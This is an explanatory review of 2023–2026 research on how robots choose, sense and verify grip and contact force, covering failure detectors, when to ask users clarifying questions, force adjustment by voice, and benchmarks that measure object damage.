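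One of SAFE's real tasks was "press the button", but the labels recorded only success or failure. A robot that crushed a carton and still put it in the right place would count as a success, and training would teach the detector to give such runs a low failure score. The models in the study also had no force input. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a failure to respond to contact forces as one of the two main problems VLA models have in such tasks. A policy that doesn't respond to force is unlikely to represent it, so a detector that reads the policy's activity may find little information about force.

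*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of detector more reliable by training and calibrating it on runs with added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. These changes alter the images and instructions the model receives, but not the force.

### Why a camera notices a crushed carton late

Other detectors use images. The one in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) compares the live camera view with views from normal runs and treats large differences as a sign of trouble. This method can detect a hand in front of the camera, but too much grip force may not change the image until something is damaged.

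Suppose a robot squeezes a carton whose sides have a stiffness of 20,000 N/m and buckle at 40 N. The sides move only 2 mm before they buckle. In a camera image that is 256 pixels wide and shows half a metre of table, 2 mm is about one pixel, and the fingers probably hide it. The first image that looks different therefore shows a carton that is already crushed. A sensor in the fingers could easily measure the force as it rises from 0 to 40 N, but vision models can rarely estimate it.

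*CoTacWAM* (2026) uses a failure detector that is separate from the policy. The detector uses touch and the robot's own position to confirm that an attempt has failed, and the policy starts a correction only after that confirmation.

### A test on contact errors

In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested one of SAFE's detectors on errors that involve force. They collected 2,852 recordings of 18 tasks on a real robot, including pressing switches, wiping a vase and inserting plugs. People marked every video frame in which the contact went wrong. The errors included pressing too weakly to work a switch, wiping with uneven pressure, and inserting with too much force.

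The researchers' own system, MAIA, predicts how the images and the force will change if the robot carries out its next 50 planned steps, about 1.7 seconds of movement. A second network uses these predictions to estimate whether an error is coming. The researchers compared the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors caught and the share of normal moments not flagged as errors. Guessing would score 0.5.

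| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, retrained on these errors | 0.724 | 0.495 |
| MAIA, cameras only | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MAIA, cameras and planned movements | 0.665 | 0.648 |
| MAIA, with force as well | 0.765 | 0.710 |

SAFE did fairly well on familiar tasks, so the activity inside π0.5 contains some signs of contact errors. On new tasks, SAFE was no better than guessing. MAIA had an advantage there because it received ten recordings of each new task, while SAFE received none. Without those recordings, MAIA scored 0.615, which is still better than SAFE but far from reliable.

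Adding force data helped most in wiping and in tasks where an object has to follow a fixed path. It made almost no difference on the new pressing task, which used a pump bottle. The cameras-only version scored 0.668 there and the full version 0.662. Even on familiar tasks, MAIA gave a sustained warning before only 46% of errors, typically a little under a second ahead.

Qiao and colleagues also used the warnings to choose actions. π0.5 proposed eight sets of movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 trials for each method, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. In the pressing tasks it rose from 48.3% to 54.2%, which could be due to chance. Unlike BOKBO, the system always acts, even when it predicts that all eight options will go wrong.

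The scores group errors by task, so they don't show whether MAIA is better at noticing too little force or too much. The distinction matters because a warning that comes a second late still lets a robot press a switch again if it pressed too lightly, but comes too late to save a carton it has squeezed too hard.

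## When should a robot ask how hard, and does asking help?

A robot that doesn't know how hard to press can ask a person, but the question interrupts them and helps only if they can give a useful answer. The robot can also do nothing, as BOKBO does when it predicts too much force. This avoids damage, but a lid the robot was meant to close stays open.

### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

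Asking is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

(*p*<sub>guess</sub> − *p*<sub>answer</sub>) × *H* > *c*

Here *p*<sub>guess</sub> is the chance of damage if the robot acts on its own estimate, *p*<sub>answer</sub> is the chance of damage once the user has answered, *H* is the harm if damage occurs, and *c* is the burden of asking the question.

Suppose a robot is clearing a table, and asking a question takes 20 seconds of the user's time. The robot has a 5% chance of breaking a wine glass, which would take 15 minutes (900 seconds) to sweep up and replace. If an answer cuts the risk to 1%, it saves 0.04 × 900 = 36 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. With a wooden block, the robot might have a 30% chance of gripping too hard, but that would only leave a faint mark that bothers the user for perhaps 10 seconds. Even a perfect answer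 would save only 3 seconds on average, so the robot should pick up the block without asking, even though it is much less sure of the right force for the block than for the glass.

Whether asking helps also depends on the answer. If the user replies "just be careful" and the risk falls only from 5% to 4%, the answer saves 9 seconds on average, which is less than the 20 seconds spent asking. If the same answer applies to a dozen glasses, it saves 108 seconds, and asking is worthwhile.

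### Starting softly

A robot often doesn't need to ask, because it can start with a light force and increase it until the task succeeds. The gripper in Exp-Force did this when it tightened after a slip. This works only if too little force does no harm and the robot can tell when the force is enough.

Gripping a full glass doesn't meet the harmlessness condition, because a robot with too weak a grip may drop the glass before it can tighten. Rubbing someone's back doesn't meet the other condition, because only the person can tell when the pressure is right.

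Breaking something is different because the user can't see a partial result and correct it. An egg stays whole until the force is high enough to break it. If the robot has misunderstood and the user wanted the egg whole, increasing the force slowly only delays the mistake. The robot has to resolve any doubt about whether to break something before it reaches the breaking force, and it usually doesn't know what that force is.

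### Probing the object

A robot can also test an object before choosing how hard to grip it. The method in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) squeezes in small steps and compares the change in force with how far the fingers move. If 1 N of extra force moves them 0.5 mm, the object's stiffness is 2,000 N/m. The robot then grips stiffer objects harder.

Gripping stiffer objects more firmly works for fruit and cardboard, but a wine glass shouldn't get a firmer grip than a peach just because it is stiffer. A robot can measure an object's stiffness harmlessly with a light squeeze, but it can measure the object's strength directly only by breaking it.

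Probing also takes time. In *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (2026), the gripper stops at a force of

*F* = *ε* *k* *D*

where *k* is the estimated stiffness, *D* the estimated width of the fruit and *ε* the largest acceptable compression as a share of that width. With *ε* at 5%, a fruit 30 mm wide with a stiffness of 6,000 N/m would get 9 N.

Without probing, the stiffness estimate was about 71% of the actual value, which would lower the 9 N force to 6.4 N. After five probing cycles, the estimate was about 87%. Probing raised the grasp success rate from 84% to 94% and the average time from 40 to 47 seconds. Over 100 attempts, that adds 700 seconds and prevents ten failures, so probing saves time overall if a failed grasp wastes more than 70 seconds.

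In the same experiments, a gripper that always assumed the softest fruit held only 28% of the largest fruit, compared with 68% when it used the stiffness estimate. Damage was close to zero either way, so the extra caution only caused more failed grasps.

Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, consider separate probing too slow where speed matters and estimate the object's properties during the grasp itself. Their friction formula has an extra term:

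*μF* + *τA* = *mg*

Here *A* is the area of contact and *τ* is how strongly each unit of that area resists sliding. A soft object spreads against the fingers, which increases *A* and reduces the grip force *F* the robot needs. Soft fingers have the same effect, which may partly explain why the effective friction coefficients in Exp-Force were so high.

The robot first recognises the kind of object, such as a pepper. It then draws possible combinations of mass, elasticity and friction from measurements of 270 fruits and vegetables. As the fingers close and lift, a network scores how well each combination fits the touch readings. The target force is an average of the minimum force for each combination, weighted by those scores, and the model updates it 250 times a second. In successful grasps, this method used less than half the excess force of methods that don't adapt.

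A robot that aims for the average force treats too much and too little force as equally bad. If it considers 2 N and 6 N equally likely to be right, it will aim for 4 N and drop the heavier object. Dropping a full glass is worse than squeezing it slightly too firmly, so the robot should aim above the average.

All this tells the robot about the object. No amount of squeezing reveals how hard the user wants a vase wiped.

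### How KnowNo decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask which action to take. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold and asks the user to choose if more than one remains.

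KnowNo sets the threshold using past examples with known answers, usually 400. For each example, it calculates 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To include the correct option about 85% of the time, it sets the threshold at 1 − *q*, where *q* is roughly the 341st score.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.3, and the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are above the threshold and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.08, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

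In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it always followed the model's top choice. But it asked in 92% of trials, which is about 2.6 trials with questions for each failure avoided. Ren and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less.

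KnowNo's rule sets a target success rate without accounting for how bad each failure would be. It applies the same threshold to putting a metal bowl in a microwave as to putting a block in the wrong place. A designer who wanted the robot to ask about the wine glass but not the wooden block would have to set a stricter target for glasses.

KnowNo's closest case to an unspecified magnitude was an instruction to move "a few blocks", which left the number unclear. Force would be harder to fit into this method. If the options were wiping at 1 N, 2 N and so on up to 10 N, the model would probably have low confidence in each. Calibration would then lower the threshold, so several options would usually pass and the robot would ask even when any of the ten would do. The options would need to be far enough apart to produce different results.

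### Acting, asking or learning

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the user picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system takes ten proposed action sequences from the robot's policy, and a second model predicts what the cameras would show after each. A VLM describes the predicted results, and another compares the descriptions with the instruction.

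The robot then uses a calibrated set, similar to KnowNo's, to decide what to do. If one result remains in the set, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and correct it, then learns from the correction.

The robot asked which bin a cup should go in or which hole a table leg should fit. On ambiguous instructions, the system succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a version without calibration or questions, but that is a difference of three trials in 20, which could be chance. People also had to correct the robot less often. In the cup task, they were in control for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help because several trained copies of its policy disagreed.

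In that comparison, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human control. Each question therefore adds very little to the total, which favours a system that asks many of them.

The system would probably miss uncertainty about how much force to use. Predicted videos of a 4 N wipe and an 8 N wipe would look almost the same, and the VLM would describe both as wiping the vase. The system merges identical descriptions, so only one option would remain and the robot would act without asking. Predicting force as well as images, as MAIA does, might let the VLM tell the two wipes apart.

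### Choosing what to ask

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, start from the point where the robot already knows it must ask. Given "bring me a drink" and several drinks, their method chooses the question with the highest information gain:

*IG*(*a*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *a*)

*H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about which object the user means, and *H*(*C* | *a*) is the average uncertainty left after a question about attribute *a*, such as colour. If the user could equally likely mean any of four drink cans, *H*(*C*) is 2 bits. If two cans are red and two are blue, asking about colour leaves 1 bit. If every can has a different label, asking about the label is better because it leaves no uncertainty.

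When two questions tie, the method picks the one that is easier to answer, using rankings from a survey of 1,200 people. Respondents looked at an image of an object, closed it and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour generally ranked high, and size came last for all six kinds of object.

In a crowdsourced test without a robot, one question from this method led to the right object in 88.5% of cases. The rate was 79.4% when a VLM wrote its own question and 73.7% when the VLM had to choose a single attribute itself.

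Maximising information gain would pick a bad question about force. If 16 forces are equally likely, "How many newtons would you like?" would gain 4 bits, while "Harder or softer than last time?" would gain at most 1. The formula assumes that the user can answer, but few people could answer the question about newtons. The method would still choose it, because it considers ease of answering only to break ties.

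Vague commands such as "clean the desk" need more than one question. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that asks where things should go, then generates an image of the tidied scene for the user to confirm. Six participants tried it on three scenes, with models from early 2025. They rated the final image 2.90 out of 5 for how well it matched their intention, compared with 1.40 for Gemini 2.0 without questions. Giving Gemini the answers the chatbot had collected raised its score to 2.97, so the gain came from the questions rather than the image generator.

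A picture of the intended result can specify some amounts, such as how hard to press, as well as positions. A user could choose between images of dough with a dimple and dough pressed flat, and the robot could press until the dough matched. A picture wouldn't help with wiping a vase, because the clean vase looks the same after a light wipe and a firm one.

In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) look for ambiguity in the model's attention, the weight it gives each part of the image while processing the instruction. With two apples on a table, "the apple" produces two peaks of attention, and a small network learns to treat this pattern as a reason to ask. With one lid in view, "press the lid" would presumably produce a single peak, so the detector would find no ambiguity.

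### Doubt about what to do physically

*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing physical contact. It uses the term "functional uncertainty" for not knowing which physical interactions a task requires. For example, a robot looking for a barrel of hazardous material may first have to pull away a tarp that hides the label.

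A second system called CLUE, unrelated to the one above, explores instead of asking. A language model keeps a list of what it has confirmed, what it suspects and what is still unclear, and revises its plan after each action. On a four-legged Spot robot, the system completed 13 of 15 tasks. The same robot completed 14 with step-by-step instructions, and 3 with a planner that couldn't revise its plan. Each task ran only once. In one failure, the user needed something to carry a robot outside, and the system suggested a packing box instead of a cart. A short question might have prevented this mistake.

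The system's uncertainty extends only to which object to move. It can tell the robot to grasp the tarp, but its commands can't specify how hard to pull. The researchers also assume that once the robot looks in the right place, its cameras can capture everything it needs to know, but the force needed often isn't visible.

| Study | What was in doubt | How the system settled it | Force tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
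| Ren and colleagues | Which object, place or action; how many blocks | Asking | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Which bin, hole or orientation | Asking, or a person taking control | No |
| Terashima and colleagues | Which object | Asking | No |
| Bekris and colleagues | Where objects should go | Asking, then showing an image | No |
| Abrini and Chetouani | Which object | Asking | No |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Which object and which physical action | Exploring | No |

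### Changing force by speaking

BRIDGE, the system in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, lets people change how hard a robot presses. When the user speaks, it adjusts the position, speed or force of a planned movement. It also replies, either to confirm the change or to ask what the user meant.

The planned movement is a series of points, each with a position, a speed and a force. A language model, GPT-4.1, receives the points, each labelled with the nearest body part, along with the user's words and the previous exchange. It outputs multipliers, so "press harder" doubles the force and "softer" halves it. Words such as "slightly" or "much" change the multiplier, which can range from about a third to about 3.

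A request can also apply to one part of the body, in which case the change fades with distance *r* from it:

multiplier = 1 + (*k* − 1) *e*<sup>−*r*²/2*σ*²</sup>

When *σ* is 7 cm, asking for double the force at the elbow (*k* = 2) multiplies the force by 1.61 at 7 cm from the elbow and by 1.14 at 14 cm.

If a request is unclear, such as "This doesn't feel good", the robot keeps its planned movement and asks an open question. The prompt tells the model not to suggest speed, position or force, so that users can describe the problem in their own words. It also tells the model to ignore remarks that contain no clear instruction, giving "I'm sore" as an example. During a massage or a wash, that remark might well mean that the robot is pressing too hard. *PrioriTouch* treats a similar complaint, "my stomach hurts a bit", as a request to press slightly less hard on the abdomen. Reducing the force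 before asking seems the better default, since a few seconds of light pressure would do little harm.

### Three requests, eight times the force

Changes in BRIDGE accumulate. After *n* requests with the same multiplier *k*, the force is

*F*<sub>*n*</sub> = *F*<sub>0</sub> × *k*<sup>*n*</sup>

If the robot starts at 2 N and the user says "harder" three times, the force rises to 4, 8 and then 16 N, eight times the starting force. At the maximum multiplier of 3, the same three requests would raise it to 54 N, or 27 times the starting force.

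The hand never moves faster than 0.1 m/s, however often the user says "faster". The paper states no such limit on total force, only on each change. The robot's controller or motors may have imposed one, but a designer who copied the published method would have to add it:

*F*<sub>new</sub> = min(*k* × *F*<sub>old</sub>, *F*<sub>limit</sub>)

Returning to the starting force can also be slow, because "undo that" reverses only the latest change. After three doublings from 2 N to 16 N, it lowers the force only to 8 N.

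### What 18 older adults made of it

Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community tried BRIDGE. Only two had any experience with autonomous robots. In one task, a robot scratched the person's arm, and the person directed it to a marked spot. In another, it fed them applesauce at a speed they could change. In the third, it wiped their forearm four times with a dry washcloth, and they adjusted the force to their liking.

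Everyone did each task under three conditions. The robot either changed its movement and replied, changed its movement without replying, or paused and then carried on as before. On average, a change took effect 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking.

People could clearly control position and speed, getting the robot to the right spot on their arm and making the feeding three to four times faster. Across the tasks, they rated their success and control much higher when the robot acted on their requests than when it ignored them. Replies did not significantly change those ratings, but they made the robot seem more interactive and its changes easier to follow. All 18 participants preferred the version that replied.

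BRIDGE asked a question after 17% of people's utterances. The study doesn't isolate the effect of these questions, because the silent version also left out confirmations.

In the wiping task, at least three quarters of participants rated their success at 5 or more out of 7 even when the robot had not acted on their commands, and these ratings were not significantly lower than with BRIDGE. Some said they had felt the force change when it hadn't. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to believe that a command worked when its effect is hard to perceive.

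The paper reports no measured forces for the wiping task, so it doesn't show whether people got the pressure they wanted. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they did, because they were also satisfied with a robot that ignored them. A force sensor under the washcloth would have measured how hard the robot pressed, and repeating the task on another day would have shown whether people chose similar forces.

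### Questions people can answer

People rarely think in newtons, and even a rating from 1 to 10 may not mean much. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which deals with the related problem of how strongly a game controller should vibrate, points out that people have no stable internal scale, so their ratings drift over time. Its system lets users feel two vibrations, then asks which they prefer and how confident they are. It picks the next pair to learn as much as possible. Thirteen people tried it and reported high satisfaction with the vibrations it recommended. However, each choice carries less information than a rating, so the system needs more choices.

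A good comparison varies only the feature the robot is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot works out from demonstrations which features of a task the person has left unclear, such as how far to stay from a human. It then asks the person to compare two movements that differ only in one of those features. To ask about force, the robot could wipe a vase twice along the same path, once at 4 N and once at 8 N.

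Comparisons can narrow a range quickly. If the right force lies between 2 and 18 N, the robot can try 10 N and ask whether the user wants more or less. Each reliable answer halves the range, so after three answers it is 2 N wide. On a person's skin, though, starting at 10 N could hurt someone who wanted 3 N. Starting at 2 N and increasing in small steps avoids this but takes more questions.

*PrioriTouch* limits such trials on people, arguing that they are risky and that repeated feedback adds mental effort and prolongs contact. When a user complains, the robot records the complaint as a large or small increase or decrease for that part of the body. It then moves away and uses a simulation to work out which contacts to prioritise before it touches the person again.

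For handling objects, users may find it easier to demonstrate the force, by squeezing a sensor or guiding the gripper, than to answer any question about it. They must be nearby with a free hand, though, and a person's grip may not suit a robot's harder or softer fingers.

Correction during contact suits actions, such as wiping, that last long enough to correct and do no lasting harm in the meantime. With a fragile object such as a wine glass, the robot needs its answer before it closes its fingers, because a correction may come too late. BRIDGE, for example, pauses the robot only after the user has finished speaking. If a gripper with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m per finger closes at 5 mm/s on something hard, the force rises by 5 N per second, so a two-second "stop, that's too hard" adds 10 N per finger. The delay can be much longer, as in the system from Kato and colleagues, where about 30 seconds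 passed between an instruction and the movement.

### When questions become a nuisance

A robot can easily ask too many questions. Abrini and Chetouani note that models trained on a well-known set of clarification dialogues always ask, even when the instruction is clear, because every dialogue in the set contains at least one question. Yuan and colleagues found that prompting a VLM to reason step by step before rating its options could raise the rate of questions to nearly 100%. Training data for force questions would therefore need plenty of cases where the right response is to act without asking.

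There is little direct evidence on whether a robot's questions annoy people. All participants in the BRIDGE study were positive about the clarifying questions, though one said the spoken confirmations were reassuring at first but could become "annoying" over time. Each person took part in only one session, so the study doesn't show how they would feel after a month.

A rough calculation suggests why the rate of asking would matter. Suppose someone makes 40 requests a day and each question takes 20 seconds. At BRIDGE's rate of 17%, the robot asks about seven questions, which take a little over two minutes. If it asks about 92% of requests, the share of KnowNo's trials that involved help, it asks 37 questions, which take more than 12 minutes.

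Repetition may also make each question more of a burden. If irritation doubles that burden from 20 to 40 seconds, the question about the wine glass is no longer worth asking, because it saved only 36 seconds on average. The robot could avoid some of this by remembering each user's answers for each kind of object, and asking again only when it meets an object unlike those it has handled before.

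## How do benchmarks tell a finished task from a damaged object?

Researchers need to check afterwards that a robot used the right force, whether it estimated that force, sensed it or asked for it. The usual score, the success rate in a simulator, doesn't measure this. LIBERO and similar benchmarks treat objects as rigid, so if the gripper closes on a simulated egg hard enough to crush a real one, the egg stays whole and the robot carries it to the plate. The benchmark checks only where the egg ended up, so the attempt counts as a success.

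The simulator already calculates contact forces to work out how objects move, so researchers can record those forces and compare them with a limit. Several benchmarks from 2026 do something like this, and they differ mainly in where the limit comes from.

### Rules for the whole episode

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tasks of two existing benchmarks, LIBERO and the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, unchanged but adds eight rules that the robot must obey throughout an episode. The table shows how often the models broke each rule, counting only episodes to which the rule applies.

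| Rule | Limit | Broken in LIBERO | Broken in RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force at any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | n/a | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | n/a | 1.0% |
| Movement of an object outside the task | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Downward slip in the gripper | 2 cm | 0% | n/a |
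| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Arm touching itself | Not allowed | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Some tasks require the robot to break a rule. For example, a bottle has to tilt by about 60° to go into a wine rack, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to that task.

Fan and colleagues tested 18 models on LIBERO, with 800 episodes each. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of episodes but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. They also tested nine models in the kitchens, with 900 episodes each. Depending on the model, the robot broke a rule in 38% to 56% of the successful episodes. The model with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, finished 81.9% of its kitchen episodes but ranked sixth of nine for obeying the rules.

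These figures include more than excessive force. A robot that nudges a neighbouring bowl by 6 mm also counts as unsafe. In the LIBERO tasks that vary the layout of the scene, such nudges were much more common than forces above 200 N.

Fan and colleagues also used the rules for training. They paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs. Almost all the unsafe examples involved pushing a neighbouring object, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method could teach the model to apply less force.

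### Scoring 201 N and 300 N

A pass-or-fail rule treats a contact of 201 N the same as one of 500 N. Fan and colleagues therefore added a severity score. For a rule with an upper limit *L*, it is

*d* = min(1, max(0, *x* − *L*) / (*S* − *L*))

where *x* is the highest value in the episode and *S* is a level they regard as clearly severe. For force, *L* is 200 N and *S* is 400 N. A peak of 201 N scores 1/200 = 0.005, and a peak of 300 N scores 100/200 = 0.5. Anything from 400 N upwards scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and a model's score is the average over all its episodes, with safe ones counting as zero.

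Severity and frequency can rank models differently. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, partly because it rarely succeeded, but it had the worst severity score of the nine models, 0.318. The severity score is less suited to comparing different rules. Pushing a bowl 7.5 mm and hitting something with 300 N both score 0.5, though nobody would consider the push as harmful.

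The score also ignores how long a violation lasts. In LIBERO, the force typically stayed above 200 N for a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. Fan and colleagues rescored the episodes, counting only force violations that lasted at least two steps. This removed 64% of the force violations in LIBERO and 30% of those in the kitchens. The fifteen models with high success rates were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes.

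### A damage threshold for each grasp

In *ManiPhysicsBench*, Park and colleagues base their limits on how strong the object is. They compiled a library of 91 objects: 50 household items, 33 industrial products and 8 laboratory items. Each entry gives the object's shape, mass and material properties, with the sources of the data. The benchmark uses a small selection of these objects in pick-and-place tasks.

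The robot does the task in an ordinary simulator with rigid objects, while the software records where the fingers touch the object, in which direction they squeeze and how hard. Afterwards, a separate program builds a deformable model of the object from many small elements. It squeezes this model at the recorded points between soft silicone pads and increases the force until damage occurs. A grasp counts as damaging if its recorded force was higher than the force that caused damage in the model. An episode fails the damage test if it includes any damaging grasp.

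The definition of damage depends on the object:

- Brittle objects such as eggs fail when the stress in the material reaches its breaking strength, which is 19.9 megapascals for eggshell.
- Soft foods such as strawberries fail when at least 1% of their volume has deformed permanently.
- Thin-walled containers such as paper cups fail when any part of the wall has deformed permanently. The plastic portion cup also fails if its walls nearly meet.

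The damage threshold for a rigid simulation has to be raised, because real pads and objects compress, which reduces the force from a position-controlled gripper. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m per finger, the force of each finger falls by 0.5 N for every millimetre that the pads and object compress in total. If damage occurs at 5 N after 2 mm of compression, the program uses a threshold of 6 N.

The table gives the forces per finger and the combined results of ten public models on SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates tests on real robots. Here it simulates a WidowX arm. Each model made 12 attempts with each object.

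| Object | Force needed to lift | Median force at damage | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.43 N | 5.1 N | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Cherry tomato | 0.57 N | 11.0 N | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Walnut | 0.10 N | 63.5 N | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Boiled potato | 0.63 N | 8.2 N | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | 0.15 N | 6.4 N | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Plum | 0.52 N | 32.3 N | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Paper cup | 0.01 N | 1.8 N | 33.3% | 3.3% |
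| Plastic portion cup | 0.01 N | 1.6 N | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Plastic drink bottle | 0.40 N | 17.0 N | 70.0% | 68.3% |

Leaving out the walnut, plum and bottle, which are hard to damage, Park and colleagues report an average success rate of 48.3% and a safe success rate of 13.5%. Even the lower figure overstates how well the robots handled most of the objects, because 78 of the 97 safe successes came from the cherry tomato. With the other five objects, the robots completed the task in 260 of 600 attempts, only 19 of them without damage.

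On LIBERO, which uses the larger Panda arm, twelve models averaged 12.3% success and 1.9% safe success on the same kinds of object. Safe success was low mostly because the models failed the task altogether, and five never succeeded with any object. Three of those five, OpenVLA-OFT, RIPT-VLA and VLA-Adapter, finished more than 97% of LIBERO's own tasks in the tests by Fan and colleagues, so they seem to have failed because the objects were unfamiliar, before grip force mattered.

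The position of the fingers matters as well as the force. The portion cup survived 8 of 14 successful attempts on LIBERO but only 2 of 28 on SimplerEnv. Park and colleagues explain that the cup's strength varies a lot with where the gripper holds it, which a single threshold for the whole cup would not capture.

### What counts as a broken egg?

The egg's threshold of about 5 N is the force at which a small crack forms on the inside of the shell, under the pad, and stops before the shell breaks. This is well below the force that breaks the shell. In published tests that loaded half-eggshells at different points, they broke at about 35 to 50 N. Park and colleagues ran their shell model on the same tests and predicted the breaking forces to within 8% to 21%, without adjusting the model to fit.

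They justify this strict definition with the US grading rules for eggs, under which even a hairline crack disqualifies an egg from the standard retail grades. That suits a robot packing eggs for sale, but a hairline crack doesn't matter if the egg is going into an omelette. The choice of definition could reverse some results. A benchmark that counted only broken shells might record no eggs broken by squeezing, because the Panda is limited to 20 N per finger.

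For most other objects, Park and colleagues deliberately count damage only once it has gone somewhat beyond its first signs, which leaves a margin for errors in the model. The benchmark also covers only damage from squeezing, so an egg that cracks because the robot drops it onto the plate still counts as undamaged.

### Can gripper labels teach a gentler grip?

The models closed the gripper almost fully on every object. For each grasp they analysed, Park and colleagues calculated which closing commands would have held the object without damaging it. The researchers found such commands every time, even when they halved or doubled the gripper stiffness, so the models could have succeeded by closing the gripper less.

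To test whether the open-or-closed training labels were the cause, the researchers changed the labels in BridgeData V2. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the instructions and identified objects that a full-strength grip could damage. The researchers then chose a target force for these objects. When they knew both the force needed to lift an object and the force that would damage it, they used the midpoint. A strawberry that takes 0.15 N to lift and is damaged at 6.4 N would get a target of about 3.3 N.

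They then converted each force into a finger position. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target of 3.3 N means aiming 3.3 mm past the point where the object stops the finger. They changed the closing labels in 8,836 of the 53,192 episodes and did not change the arm movements.

| QwenGR00T on SimplerEnv | Success | Safe success | Share of successes without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 70.8% | 13.9% | 19.6% |
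| Retrained with new labels | 38.9% | 25.0% | 64.3% |

Safe successes rose from 10 to 18 out of 72, but total successes fell from 51 to 28. Seven of the eight additional safe successes came from the boiled potato, which went from 0 of 12 to 7 of 12. Neither version moved the egg safely, and the retrained one moved it only once, compared with seven times before. The two kinds of cup also had no safe successes. The labels treated all cups alike, so the model had no examples showing that paper and plastic cups need a lighter grip than other cups.

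The retrained model might have achieved similar results by gripping everything more weakly, so the researchers also tested it on a slippery ice cube, which needs a strong grip. It still closed the gripper almost fully, so it had evidently learned to treat objects differently. It succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 for the public version.

It is less clear that the new labels caused the drop in overall success from 51 to 28. The public version had also been trained on a second collection of demonstrations and with different settings. Park and colleagues did not retrain a control model on the original labels, which would show how much of the drop comes from retraining alone.

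### Soft objects

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftVTBench*, simulate soft objects directly, so an object changes shape while the robot holds it. Their score depends on how much the object deforms. At each moment, the software measures how far the points inside it have moved relative to each other, ignoring any movement of the object as a whole. It divides the result by the object's size to give a deformation *D*. A success counts as safe if

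max *D* / *τ* ≤ 1

where *τ* is the tolerance for that object. To set *τ*, the researchers had a scripted gripper squeeze each object from loosely to tightly and took the 90th percentile of the deformation among stable grasps. The tolerance therefore describes a fairly tight but ordinary grip, and Jing and colleagues state that it is not a real damage threshold.

The tests covered three policies, each with and without touch sensing, on two groups of tasks. Across these twelve cases, the share of successful episodes that exceeded the tolerance ranged from 0.7% to 24%.

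The benchmark also allows a cleaner test of gripper labels, because each demonstration includes both open-or-closed and continuous commands. On tasks with varied objects, switching π0.5 to continuous commands without touch input raised success from 30.2% to 41.6% and safe success from 27.2% to 38.4%. On tasks with varied layouts, success fell from 34.2% to 26.0%, while safe success rose slightly, from 20.0% to 22.6%. Finer gripper control can reduce excessive squeezing without always lowering overall success, so the large drop in *ManiPhysicsBench* seems less inevitable.

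The results for touch were less consistent. An early version of the work, *SoftVTBench* (2026), reported that touch raised safe success from 21.4% to 35.6% on tasks with varied objects. In the later version, where all three policies used continuous gripper commands, touch slightly lowered safe success on those tasks for each policy. It helped more often when the lighting, weight or stiffness differed from the training data.

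### Damage that accumulates

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object a health value that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. At each step, the mechanical damage is

*d* = Λ × max(*αF*<sub>impact</sub> + *βF*<sub>squeeze</sub> − *E*, 0)

Here *F*<sub>impact</sub> is the force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and *F*<sub>squeeze</sub> is the remaining force. *E* is the load the object can bear without damage, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above that load. Heat and spilled water can also cause damage.

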